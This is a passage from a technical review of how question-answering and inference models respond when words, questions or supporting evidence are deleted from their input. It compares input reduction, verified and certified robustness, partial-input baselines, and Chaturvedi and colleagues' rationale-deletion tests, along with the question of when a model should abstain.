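The first sum runs over ordinary examples and rewards correct answers. The second runs over reduced examples x̃, and λ sets its weight. H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. With two possible answers, probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.30, while 0.5 and 0.5 have the maximum, 0.69. Maximizing the second sum trains the model to give low-confidence answers on reduced examples.

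After fine-tuning, reduced SQuAD questions averaged 4.97 words instead of 2.27, and the F1 score of people answering them rose from 31.72 to 51.61. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which the model answered with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on questions shortened at random to the same lengths had no such effect, so the choice of words to remove mattered.

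People still did far worse on the new reduced questions than on the full ones. The test also uses the same procedure that produced the extra training examples, and gains of that kind can be narrow, as training on AddSent had shown.

### Is there a right response to "did"?

One objection to input reduction is that the reduced questions are not natural text, so it is unclear what a model should do with them. A model is undersensitive only if it keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed, and the question "did" has no correct answer, unless abstention counts as one. DrQA also had to select a span from the passage, and "Colorado Springs experiments" is a reasonable guess at what a question about that passage would ask for.

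The objection that the model cannot abstain explains its prediction better than its confidence. A model that has to choose an answer can still spread its probability over many spans, so a confidence of 0.91 is hard to justify when the question is only the word "did".

High confidence is also better evidence of a fault after the first deletion than after the last. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is one word away from an ordinary question. A user could easily type it by accident, and a reader can see that a team's name is missing. Feng and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast their reduced questions, which start from valid ones, with the meaningless images that other researchers built from noise. The average of 2.27 words describes only the questions at the end of the process.

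Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, call exactly how probabilities should respond to deletion "contentious". They require that a model not become more confident as words are deleted, which is hard to dispute. Welbl also led the undersensitivity study mentioned earlier, which substitutes words in the question.

### Proving that confidence never rises

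Welbl and colleagues tested this requirement on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the premise describes a little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy, and the hypothesis is "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy." The model predicted entailment with 86.4% confidence, which rose to 91.9% after the researchers deleted some words from the premise.

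Their specification rules this out:

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting words from x

Here x is the full input and ŷ is the label the model gives it. The rule is weak because it never requires the label to change. Even a model whose probabilities never changed would satisfy it. It still has legitimate exceptions. If the hypothesis is "The man is tired", deleting "somewhat" from the premise "The man is somewhat tired" should make entailment more likely. Welbl and colleagues judged such words to be very rare in their data.

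A beam search can find violations, but it can't prove that none exist. A premise of 12 words has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets of words to check, and one of 20 words has more than a million. Interval bound propagation covers all of them at once:

1. For the numbers the model computes from the words, find the lowest and highest values that any deletion could produce. Some of these numbers are weighted averages of word vectors. An average always stays within the range of the vectors that go into it, so the full set of vectors gives safe limits.
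2. Carry the ranges through each later layer. If a and b both lie between 1 and 2, then 2a − b lies between 0 and 3.
3. At the last layer, read off the highest probability that the original label could reach.
4. If this is no higher than the model's original confidence, the example satisfies the specification.

The ranges can be wider than necessary. If a and b both lie between 1 and 2 and are always equal, 2a − b equals a and so lies between 1 and 2, but the method gives 0 to 3. An example can therefore fail the check even though it satisfies the rule, but any example that passes does satisfy it. The method is fast, however. It checked 300 examples in 3 seconds, while beam search took 505 seconds and an exhaustive search took almost 13 hours, even when limited to 200,000 model runs per example.

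Welbl and colleagues also trained models to pass by penalizing them when the upper limit exceeded the original confidence. The table gives percentages of the test set of SNLI, a standard dataset for the task. The last two columns count only examples that the model also labelled correctly.

| Training method | Correct label | Proved to satisfy the rule | No violation found by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
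| Standard | 77.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Feng and colleagues' entropy method | 77.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Training on violations found by beam search | 76.1 | 5.5 | 23.8 |
| Training with interval bounds | 75.5 | 18.4 | 19.3 |

With standard training, the model labels 77.2% of examples correctly, but beam search can raise its confidence in nearly all of them. The 2.8% figure is therefore low mostly because of the model itself, and only slightly because of the wide ranges.

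The higher figure of 18.4% should be read with care because it measures only what the method can prove. On inputs of at most 12 tokens, where exhaustive search is feasible, 20.7% of examples satisfied the rule after training with interval bounds. Training on violations found by beam search did better, with 31.9% satisfying it, although interval bounds could prove that the rule held for only 5.1%.

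The accuracy lost by training with interval bounds also varied between datasets. On MultiNLI, a second, more varied dataset, this training raised the share of cases proved from 7.8% to 17.4% but cut accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0%. Guessing among the three labels gets about a third right.

### Deletion as an attack

Other researchers want the prediction to survive deletion. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) treats input reduction as an attack on text classifiers that succeeds if the label changes, whereas Feng and colleagues were worried that the label stayed the same.

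The texts are very different, though. Zhang and colleagues classified news stories by topic, and product and film reviews by sentiment, with average lengths of 43 to 215 words. A positive film review usually stays positive after losing a few words. The researchers also kept an attack only if a separate model rated the edited text as similar to the original. GPT-3.5 rated 73% to 78% of the successful input-reduction attacks, depending on the dataset, as preserving the meaning. In some of the others, the classifier may have been right to change its label.

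The usual way to guarantee a stable label is randomized smoothing. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, make thousands of copies of a text and delete each word of each copy with a fixed probability p. A classifier labels every copy, and the most common label wins. If the winner's share of the votes is at least μ₁ and the runner-up's is at most μ₂, the winner stays the same under any r edits, where

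r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. An edit can be a deletion, an insertion or a substitution of one word.

Suppose p is 0.9, the winner has 95% of the votes and the runner-up has 5%. The formula gives r = 5. If an attacker substitutes five words, the random deletion removes all five from a copy with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the attack has no effect on those copies. The attack can therefore change at most 41% of the votes, which leaves the winner with at least 54% and the runner-up with at most 46%. With six substitutions, the attacker could change up to 47% of the votes, enough to reverse the result, so the guarantee covers only five. Because Huang and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a sample, their guarantees hold with 95% confidence.

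The votes are accurate only if the classifier works on text with most of its words missing, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on such text. They deleted 95% of the words in SatNews, a dataset for detecting unreliable news whose articles average 385 words. Accuracy was 94.2% for an ordinary classifier and 92.1% for theirs, and the median guarantee covered eight edits. On film reviews, with 90% of the words deleted, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3% and the median guarantee covered two edits. They also argue that, by this measure, the guarantees in *Text-CRS* cover no edits for texts longer than two words.

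Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the deletion rate at 1 − k/n for a text of n words, which leaves about k words whatever the length, with a minimum rate for short texts. This method and a version that tunes the rate for different lengths raised the mean number of guaranteed edits by more than 50% on average.

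Smoothing thus trains a classifier to keep its label when nine in ten words are missing, which looks much like the behaviour that Feng and colleagues call pathological. Keeping the label makes sense for a news article, where many words indicate the same label, but less sense for the Broncos question, where a single word identified the team.

A certificate counts edits regardless of whether they change the correct label. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The film is not good" negative, with a guarantee that covers one edit. It must then also label "The film is good" negative, which is wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *CERT-ED* that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserved meaning.

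Researchers in both lines of work call their goal robustness, and a model can sometimes satisfy both. If its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after a deletion but its label stays the same, it meets both Welbl and colleagues' rule and the certificate's requirement. But a model that stopped giving its answer when "Broncos" was deleted would do worse under the certificate. A score for "robustness to deletion" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the deleted words mattered to the answer.

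### Hiding the whole question or passage

Researchers can also hide an entire part of the input instead of deleting selected words. If a model can answer without the passage, the question or the answer options must contain clues to the answer, or the model must have learned the answer in training. If it can answer without the question, the passage must contain an obvious thing to ask about.

Scores on such partial inputs vary widely between datasets. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested models on five benchmarks with only the question or only the passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories, passage-only models got more than half the answers right and sometimes matched models with the full input. In the Children's Book Test, which supplies 20 sentences of a story, models did about as well with only the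 last sentence as with all 20. Models given partial input did worse on SQuAD than on these two datasets. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that automated systems beat chance by a significant margin with part of the passage or none of it, and suggested that test writers use such systems to measure how much a question depends on general knowledge.

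Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT models on full questions and removed words only at test time. In a separate test, they kept the questions intact and shuffled the passage's sentences. The table shows F1 on each dataset.

| Dataset | Full input | First half of question | First word only | No question | Shuffled passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
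| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 70.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 38.7 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 64.5 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 32.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 48.2 |

On Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, a model given only the first word of the question gets about two thirds of the full score. A word like "who" or "when" indicates the type of answer needed, and a passage may contain only a few names or dates. Sen and Saffari tried a simple program that answers "who" with the first person mentioned, "when" with the first date, and so on. It reached over 40% of BERT's score on every dataset except NewsQA.

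The score of 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0 with no question is close to the roughly 50 that a model would get by always abstaining, because about half of the test questions are unanswerable. Sen and Saffari attribute most of the rise from 22.8 to 49.5 to unanswerable questions. They kept the original reference answers, so abstaining on a blank question, though sensible, counts as correct only if the missing question was unanswerable.

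Shuffling the sentences lowered the SQuAD model's score by only five points. This small drop is weak evidence of poor reading if the answer lies in a single sentence, because shuffling leaves that sentence intact and a person could often still find the answer.

Sen and Saffari also replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random text from the same passage. The SQuAD model still scored 32.1 on answerable test questions, down from 78.5. They conclude that some test questions are trivial. But the SQuAD training set has more than 130,000 examples, most of them answerable, so thousands of correct answers remained for the model to learn from.

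A high score on partial input shows that a model can do well on a dataset by means other than reading. That score is also a better baseline than zero. If a question-only model scores 60% and a full model scores 80%, at most 20 points of the full model's score require the passage.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when models score low on partial input, because some shortcuts need both the question and the passage. Models scored low on partial input from SQuAD in Kaushik and Lipton's tests, but the insertion attacks suggest that models trained on SQuAD matched words between the question and the passage. Hiding either one removes the overlap, so a partial-input test can't detect that shortcut.

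A high score on partial input also doesn't show how a particular model works. If a question-only model scores 60% and the full model scores 80%, the full model might use the same shortcut for 60 of its points, or it might read the passage for all 80. The question-only model is a separate model with different training, so its success shows only that the shortcut exists. Sen and Saffari's test is more informative because it uses the same model throughout, but a model that guesses well without a question may still read the question when it has one. To find out whether a model's answer depends on the passage, researchers need to compare its answers to the same question with and without the supporting text.

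## Deleting the passage text that supports the answer

Chaturvedi and colleagues made that comparison on CoQA and HotpotQA, whose annotators had marked the evidence for each answer. They deleted the marked sentences, asked the same questions again, and counted how often each model still gave its original answer. Six fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which date from 2018 and 2019, did so for 44% to 70% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. The
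study also covers two InstructGPT models from 2022, so all its findings are about older systems. The figures below come from the 2024 journal version, except for two results from the 2022 preprint.

### Semantic faithfulness

The property under test is semantic faithfulness. A model is semantically faithful to a text if it gives an answer exactly when the meaning of the text supports that answer. Let T be the text, Q the question and ψ a possible answer. "T, Q ⊩ ψ" means that the text supports ψ as an answer to Q, and "M_T, Q ⊩ ψ" means that the model gives the answer ψ after reading T. The model is faithful if

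T, Q ⊩ ψ if and only if M_T, Q ⊩ ψ

The full definition also requires a faithful model to treat two answers or two questions alike if they mean the same thing given the text.

The "if and only if" means that the model must give the answers the text supports and no others. An ordinary test set in which every question has an answer provides little evidence of what a model does when the text supports no answer. Deleting the rationale creates such cases. If the original text T supports "park" and the text after the deletion, d(T), does not, a faithful model answers "park" for T but not for d(T).

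Switching to "office" would also violate the definition, but the study's main score only counts how often the model repeats the original answer.

### What an unchanged answer implies

The study argues from a counterfactual definition of cause, in which one thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. If a model answers "park" both with and without the sentence about the park, it did not need that sentence to produce the answer.

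The test can support Chaturvedi and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that the rationale is not necessary for computing the answer. They sometimes go further and conclude that the deleted information is "not causally involved" in the model's inference, but that doesn't follow. A model could take its answer from the rationale when the rationale is there and guess when it is not, just as a hospital runs on mains power and switches to a generator when the mains fail.

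A changed answer is also limited evidence of comprehension. It shows that something in the deleted sentences affected the model's answer, but this could be a single name or number that the model picked without understanding the sentence.

### Four versions of each story

Deleting the rationale works as a test only if the rest of the passage doesn't contain the same information. In one CoQA story, Sandy says in tears that her father has lost his job, and the question is "Who was unemployed?" Her friend Jane later repeats the news. If the researchers had deleted only Sandy's line, which is the annotated rationale, "Sandy's father" would still have been the right answer. They therefore prepared the CoQA stories in several steps:

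1. The original story is the passage as it appears in CoQA.
2. The truncated story ends with the sentence that contains the rationale. Cutting the rest removes later repetitions. The researchers found no cases where an earlier sentence gave the answer, so they kept the earlier text.
3. The deleted version is the truncated story without any of the sentences that contain the rationale. If the answer is a span and no longer appears in the text, the researchers add it at the end as a loose fragment.
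4. The version with a generated sentence replaces this fragment with a full sentence that contains the same words. GPT-3.5 wrote these sentences.

The fragment lets an extractive model still select the original answer. It also means that either the deletion or the insertion could cause a change in the model's behaviour.

The generated sentences make the insertion look more natural. In one example, the question is how long Thomas and Rudy have been friends, and the truncated story ends with "Thomas and Rudy had been friends for almost a year." GPT-3.5 replaced that sentence with "I haven't seen my family in almost a year due to the pandemic." The larger XLNet still answered "almost a year".

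The CoQA development set has 7,983 questions. The researchers dropped those whose rationale begins in the first sentence, which left 7,271. They added the answer back for 5,351 of these, or 74%. GPT-3.5 wrote a suitable sentence for 4,329, and the researchers discarded the other 1,022, so the version with generated sentences has 6,249 questions.

For HotpotQA they gave the models only the two relevant paragraphs, because the models could read no more than 512 tokens at once. They found no repeated evidence in these paragraphs and skipped the truncation. They added the answer back for 5,855 of 7,119 questions, or 82%.

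### How often the answer survived

The researchers first trained each model on the original passages. The table gives exact match for the larger version of each model, with the percentage of "unknown" replies in brackets. Exact match always compares the model's reply with the original answer, so a high score after the deletion is a bad result.

| Passage | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large |
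|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, original | 71.1 (2.0) | 77.7 (1.7) | 78.9 (0.9) |
| CoQA, truncated | 72.1 (2.3) | 77.3 (2.7) | 78.5 (2.6) |
| CoQA, rationale deleted, answer as a fragment | 57.8 (3.8) | 55.7 (22.4) | 44.3 (31.7) |
| CoQA, rationale deleted, answer in a generated sentence | 46.3 (8.8) | 32.0 (22.2) | 42.4 (26.2) |
| HotpotQA, original | 59.6 (0.2) | 64.5 (0.2) | 66.1 (0.2) |
| HotpotQA, rationale deleted, answer as a fragment | 53.8 (5.6) | 70.0 (2.8) | 59.1 (0.6) |
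| HotpotQA, rationale deleted, answer in a generated sentence | 54.2 (5.4) | 18.4 (3.9) | 53.7 (9.1) |

On CoQA, RoBERTa-large's score fell from 77.7 on the original stories to 55.7 after the deletion, and it answered "unknown" to 22.36% of the questions. The remaining questions, about 22%, got some other reply, which might be a wrong answer or the right phrase with different boundaries. Truncating the story had almost no effect, so the 22-point loss comes from deleting the supporting text rather than from shortening the story.

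On HotpotQA, RoBERTa-large had a higher exact match score without the evidence (70.0) than with it (64.5), though F1 fell from 80.0 to 75.2. Exact match most likely rose because it penalizes wrong boundaries, and a fragment containing only the answer shows where the answer begins and ends. When the answer was inside a generated sentence, the boundaries were hard to find again, and exact match dropped to 18.4 and F1 to 40.3.

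Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that larger models mostly do worse on this test than smaller ones. This is partly because the larger models had more correct answers to repeat. Dividing the score after the deletion by the score before it gives the share of answers a model kept. On HotpotQA, this share was slightly higher for the larger version in all three families. On CoQA, it was higher for the larger version only in the BERT family.

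The two InstructGPT models write free text instead of selecting a span. Their prompt was the passage and the question. For CoQA, it also included two earlier questions and answers. The table gives exact match after the deletion.

| Model | CoQA, fragment | CoQA, generated sentence | HotpotQA, fragment | HotpotQA, generated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
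| text-davinci-003 | 28.0 | 17.3 | 25.6 | 18.0 |

The newer model repeated the original answer less often on CoQA and more often on HotpotQA. Without scores for the intact passages, it's hard to say how many answers either model changed. A model that writes free text also doesn't need the answer put back in the passage, since it can produce the word "park" from memory or by guessing. Deleting text without adding any would have been a cleaner test for these two models. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, a 2026 paper on language agents, includes an example where the passage about a museum founder's birthplace is removed and nothing replaces it.

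### Training models to answer "unknown"

The study's remedy is intervention-based training. For CoQA, the researchers trained each model on the original stories, the truncated stories and the deleted versions together. The target was "unknown" for the deleted versions and the usual answer for the others. They did the same for HotpotQA with the original and deleted versions. They used the generated sentences only for testing. The next table shows results on the same CoQA tests after this training.

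| Passage | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 (4.2) | 76.9 (2.7) | 75.8 (5.1) |
| Truncated | 70.7 (7.3) | 76.7 (4.0) | 74.1 (10.7) |
| Rationale deleted, answer as a fragment | 5.1 (94.3) | 5.0 (95.3) | 5.5 (95.4) |
| Rationale deleted, answer in a generated sentence | 32.9 (51.9) | 5.7 (93.7) | 19.5 (73.9) |

All six models, including the three smaller ones, now answered "unknown" to more than 93% of the CoQA questions and about 99% of the HotpotQA questions after the deletion.

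Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the scores on intact stories as on par with those from ordinary training. That is fair for RoBERTa-large, which lost less than a point, but XLNet-large lost 3.1 points on the original stories and 4.4 on the truncated ones. XLNet-large also answered "unknown" to 10.7% of the questions about truncated stories, up from 2.6%. Most of these answers were wrong, since the stories still contained the evidence and fewer than 1% of the development questions are officially unanswerable. Truncated stories may be more prone to this error because nearly half of the truncated passages in the training data had lost their rationale, so an early ending weakly predicted a missing answer.

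Intervention-based training also changed the vectors inside the models. The researchers compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each model has one vector that summarizes the whole input, which it uses to choose replies such as "yes", "no" and "unknown". In RoBERTa-large, the summary vectors for the original and deleted CoQA stories had an average similarity of 0.88 after ordinary training and 0.47 after intervention-based training. The similarity between original and truncated stories fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. For the individual words that the original and deleted stories share, the similarity between vectors fell less than it did for the summary vectors, from 0.95 to 0.74.

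The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned to represent each word in relation to the rationale. The word vectors partly support that interpretation. The summary vector is weaker evidence, because a model that uses it to choose "unknown" can't change its reply without changing the vector. A large change in the vector also doesn't guarantee a new answer. On HotpotQA, BERT-large's summary vectors had a similarity of only 0.53 even after ordinary training, yet the model still gave the original answer to 53.8% of the questions.

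### Changing what the evidence states

Deleting the rationale tests whether a model detects that evidence is missing. In a second experiment, called negation intervention, the researchers rewrote the evidence instead of deleting it, so that the correct answer to a yes/no question flipped. They did this by hand for 275 questions from CoQA and 159 from HotpotQA.

Few of the edits just insert "not", because the researchers worried that a crude negation would make the text read oddly and that a model might react to the oddness. Only about 25 of the 275 CoQA edits just add or remove "no" or "not". In a typical HotpotQA edit, the question is whether two publications are both magazines, and the new passage describes one of them as a book.

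The table gives the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly before the edit, after it, and both times.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | CoQA | 78.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| BERT-base | HotpotQA | 68.6 | 39.0 | 8.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | CoQA | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | HotpotQA | 84.9 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | CoQA | 94.2 | 61.5 | 56.7 |
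| text-davinci-003 | HotpotQA | 90.0 | 59.7 | 50.9 |

The last column is the most informative. A model that ignores the passage and always answers "yes" gets exactly one of the two versions right, because the correct answer flips. On HotpotQA, BERT-base got exactly one version right for 90% of the questions, so its 68.6% on the original passages is very little evidence of reading comprehension. RoBERTa-large did much better on CoQA, where its answer changed correctly with the edit two thirds of the time.

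Some of the edits are debatable. In one news story, an official says that a door "was apparently kicked in", and the answer to "Was the house broken into?" is "yes". In the rewritten story, the door was open, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". The researchers count "no" as correct, but a careful reader might say that the passage doesn't settle the question. It is unclear how much of the 20-point drop comes from edits like this, though human scores on the rewritten stories would help to show it.

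Intervention-based training made no significant difference to these results. That makes sense because a model can learn from this training to say "unknown" by checking whether relevant evidence is present, without getting better at interpreting it. Negation interventions leave relevant evidence in the passage. The researchers did not train on negated passages because fine-tuning would have needed far more examples than they could write by hand.

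They also checked whether models give the same answer to equivalent questions, as the full definition of semantic faithfulness requires. They wrote 130 one-sentence stories such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house." BERT-large correctly answered 95.2% of questions like "Was the car red?" but only 77.3% of questions like "Was there a red car?" RoBERTa-large scored 95% or more on both kinds. The smaller BERT answered "no" to every question of the first kind.

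### Why "unknown" was an unlikely reply

The deletion results depend on models having a realistic way to abstain. Only about 1,400 of CoQA's training questions (1.26%) have "unknown" as the correct answer, and *Conversational Machine Comprehension* (2020), a review of such datasets, describes even these as often erroneous. A model trained on HotpotQA can output "unknown", but that is never the correct answer in its training examples. Such models rarely abstain after a deletion, as one would expect from their training whether or not they detect that the evidence is missing.

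The kind of unanswerable question in the training data also matters. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) sorts these questions into types, including "missing information", where the passage could plausibly have contained the answer but does not. Deleting the supporting text creates this situation. Such questions are common in SQuAD 2.0 and in QuAC, another conversational dataset, so training on either would provide more relevant examples.

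The scarcity of training examples cannot fully explain the CoQA results, though, because some models evidently learned more from the few examples than others. XLNet-large and BERT-large learned from the same 1,400 examples, but XLNet-large answered "unknown" after 31.7% of the deletions and BERT-large after 3.8%.

Intervention-based training supplies the missing examples. It added 98,436 deleted stories to the CoQA training data, which raised the share of "unknown" answers from 1.26% to about 32%. On HotpotQA the share rose from zero to 49%. The original and truncated stories test whether the models simply learned to abstain everywhere, and for the most part they did not. But the training changes both how often "unknown" is correct and what kind of passage goes with it. To separate these effects, one could train a model on the same number of unanswerable questions of another kind, such as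 questions paired with the wrong story, and then run the deletion test.

The 2022 preprint does report a test on other unanswerable questions. Without training on SQuAD 2.0, XLNet-large scored an exact match of 43.7 on that dataset after ordinary training and 55.1 after intervention-based training. A model that always abstained would score around 50. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the gain to more frequent "unknown" replies, but the score alone does not show that the model abstained on the right questions.

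### The answer at the end of the passage

The fragment left at the end of the passage might explain why a model without a good way to abstain picks the original answer. Its limited options don't explain this, because it still has many spans to choose from. In one CoQA example, the question is when the library organization OCLC began. After the deletion, the passage describes the organization's mission and ends with "1967." No other date is left in the text, so a person who had to answer would also say 1967.

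The researchers avoided crude negations because a language model can detect improbable text. The same objection applies to the fragment "Alan works in an office. park.", which is more improbable than most of the sentences they were worried about.

The generated sentences control for this. They lowered RoBERTa-large's exact match from 55.7 to 32.0 on CoQA and from 70.0 to 18.4 on HotpotQA. The model's rate of "unknown" replies hardly changed, so it was still answering, but less often with the exact original phrase. XLNet-large's score on CoQA fell only from 44.3 to 42.4. The fragment thus accounts for much of RoBERTa-large's result but little of XLNet-large's.

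Even the generated sentences contain the correct words. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) found a related effect in a system that receives a HotpotQA question with a proposed answer, the evidence and an explanation. The system changed its own answer more often in response to corrupted explanations when the proposed answer was left out. Giving a model the answer in any form can make its predictions look more stable than they are.

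The fragment is also a cue during intervention-based training. A model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever a passage ends in a loose phrase, without checking for the evidence. On the generated sentences, which lack the fragment, RoBERTa-large still abstained 93.7% of the time, so it had learned something more general. BERT-large abstained only 51.9% of the time, which suggests that it had relied on the fragment for much of its success.

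In the preprint's second control, the researchers deleted the rationale and added nothing. On span questions, models with intervention-based training then answered "unknown" more than 70% of the time, compared with roughly 20% to 45% for models with ordinary training. So intervention-based training helps even without inserted text.

On HotpotQA, abstention stayed above 93% with the generated sentences, but deleting the supporting sentences may provide another cue, because it can remove names that the question mentions. One question asks about the magazine that ranked the banker Aditya Puri 24th on a list. The remaining text refers to him only as "he" and doesn't mention a ranking. A model could get this right by answering "unknown" whenever the names in the question are missing from the passage. A fairer test would keep the names and remove only the fact that answers the question.

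### Guesses and prior knowledge

Some answers are easy to guess. According to *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019), about 33.2% of CoQA answers do not appear word for word in the passage, and 78.8% of these are "yes" or "no". Yes/no questions therefore make up about 26% of the dataset. Guessing at random between "yes" and "no" would get half of them right, adding about 13 points to the exact-match score without any evidence from the passage.

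The generated sentences don't prevent models from guessing correctly on yes/no questions, because the researchers only added text for span questions. Of the 6,249 questions in that version, 1,920 had nothing added. RoBERTa-large's score of 32.0 corresponds to about 2,000 correct answers. If most of the 1,920 are yes/no questions, as seems likely from CoQA's proportions, guessing on them could account for close to half of the correct answers.

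Earlier turns of the conversation can also help the model answer. In one story, an elderly lady stands at the door with a little boy, and the deleted sentence describes a paper carrier bag in her other hand. After the deletion, the passage ends with the fragment "paper carrier bag." The model is given the earlier question "Is she carrying something?" and its answer, "yes", and then has to answer "What?" Given that exchange, "paper carrier bag" is a sensible reply and arguably a supported one.

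A model can get other answers from its training data. For example, one question is who created *Do the Right Thing*. The rationale names Spike Lee, and the generated replacement describes him only as an acclaimed filmmaker. XLNet-base still answered "Spike Lee". Under the definition of semantic faithfulness, this is a failure because the text no longer supports the answer, even though the answer is true and widely known.

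For yes/no questions, negation intervention is a good control, since a model that gives the same answer both times must be wrong once. For other questions, the most useful addition would be to have people answer from the passages with the text deleted. If they recovered "paper carrier bag" or "1967" as often as the models did, those cases would not count as a fault of the models. Feng and colleagues gave their shortened questions to people for the same reason.

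### Deleting a different sentence for comparison

An answer may have support outside the text that annotators mark. Each rationale that Reddy and colleagues collected for CoQA shows only where one person found the answer. The truncation step removes repetition later in the story, and Chaturvedi and colleagues rely on their own reading to check the earlier part. Redundancy can hide the effect of a deletion in other tasks too. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports that deleting an example from a linguistic puzzle lowers exact match only modestly, largely because other examples contain the same information. The study therefore uses a separate score to identify deletions that remove something the intended solution needs.

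A model might react to any deletion of that size, rather than to the loss of evidence in particular. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) controls for this with a "sham-drop", which removes another passage of similar length that doesn't contain the answer. However, its 64 test items can't be used to estimate how often answers survive, because the researchers chose items that models had already got wrong without the passage.

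In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) ran the comparison on a larger scale with HotpotQA and a similar dataset. For each question they deleted one supporting sentence and, separately, a non-supporting sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph. They inserted nothing in place of the deleted sentences, because their models write free text. The four models in the main test had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. In preliminary data, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63% to 78% of pairs. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier results, because HotpotQA questions usually have more than one supporting sentence and Lei and Liu removed only one.

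Lei and Liu then tested whether the deletions affected the model even when its answer stayed the same. Just before a model writes its answer, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. They correlated these scores for the full passage with those for the shortened one, so a lower correlation means that the deletion had a larger effect. Among pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer, deleting the supporting sentence had a larger effect than deleting the other sentence 82.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

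So a supporting sentence can influence a model's calculations even when the model gives the same answer without it. Lei and Liu tested newer models than Chaturvedi and colleagues, so this result may not apply to BERT or RoBERTa. But the negation results suggest the same for RoBERTa-large. On CoQA's yes/no questions, its answer correctly followed a rewritten rationale 67.3% of the time, which would be very unlikely if the rationale had no effect on its answers.

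## The right response once the evidence is gone

Chaturvedi and colleagues count it as a mistake when a model gives the same answer after the rationale for it has been deleted. They chose abstention as the right response. A model could also answer from memory, make a plausible guess, or give a different answer that the remaining text supports. Abstaining is hard to object to when the text is "Alan works in an office" and the question is where Alan goes after work, but other cases are less clear.

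### When a person would choose each response

People choose among these responses according to what they think the question is for. A pupil in a reading exam who may use only the passage will write that it doesn't contain the answer. Someone helping a friend with a crossword will use anything they know, and a quiz contestant who loses nothing by being wrong should always guess. If a test gives only a passage and a question, the input doesn't show which of these situations applies.

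The problem is clearest when the deleted fact is famous. If a passage no longer names the creator of *Do the Right Thing*, a film fan asked who made it would correctly answer "Spike Lee" in conversation and "the text doesn't say" in an exam.

The right response to a yes/no question can be just as unclear. In one CoQA story, a kitten named Cotton lives above the barn where a farmer's horses sleep. The question is "Did she live alone?", and the rationale is "But Cotton wasn't alone in her little home above the barn, oh no." XLNet answers "no" with or without that sentence, and Chaturvedi and colleagues use this as their opening example of a failure. But the horses are still in the story without it. A person might answer "no" because of them, because kittens in children's stories tend to have company, or by guessing.

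Readers can't answer questions about an invented story from memory of real facts, but they can still guess. The story about Cotton the kitten begins by calling her white. If that description is deleted and a reader is asked for her color, "white" is still an excellent guess because of her name.

The football report still supports an answer, "Collins", after the sentence about Daniel's goal is deleted, so abstaining would be wrong. The table shows what a sensible reader would probably say in each case, based on judgement rather than measurement.

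| Question after the deletion | If only the text counts | If the asker wants the best available answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who created *Do the Right Thing*? | Abstain | Spike Lee, from memory |
| Did Cotton live alone? | Abstain, or "no" if the horses count as company | No, as a guess |
| What color was Cotton? | Abstain | White, as a guess from her name |
| Who scored the farthest goal? | Collins | Collins |

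Recent papers disagree on whether a model should answer from its own knowledge when the text is not enough. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, say that a model should ideally answer whenever the text and its own knowledge are together enough, and otherwise abstain or ask for more information. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, count only the text, and call a correct answer without evidence "internal knowledge leakage". Answering "Spike Lee" is therefore ideal under the first standard and an error under the second.

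### What researchers have measured in people

Chaturvedi and colleagues write that abandoning an answer after its rationale is deleted "accords with human practice and intuition". They assume this rather than show it. The assumption matters because they define semantic faithfulness as a standard for how models should track human judgements about meaning. Nobody in this literature appears to have measured how people answer CoQA questions without the rationale.

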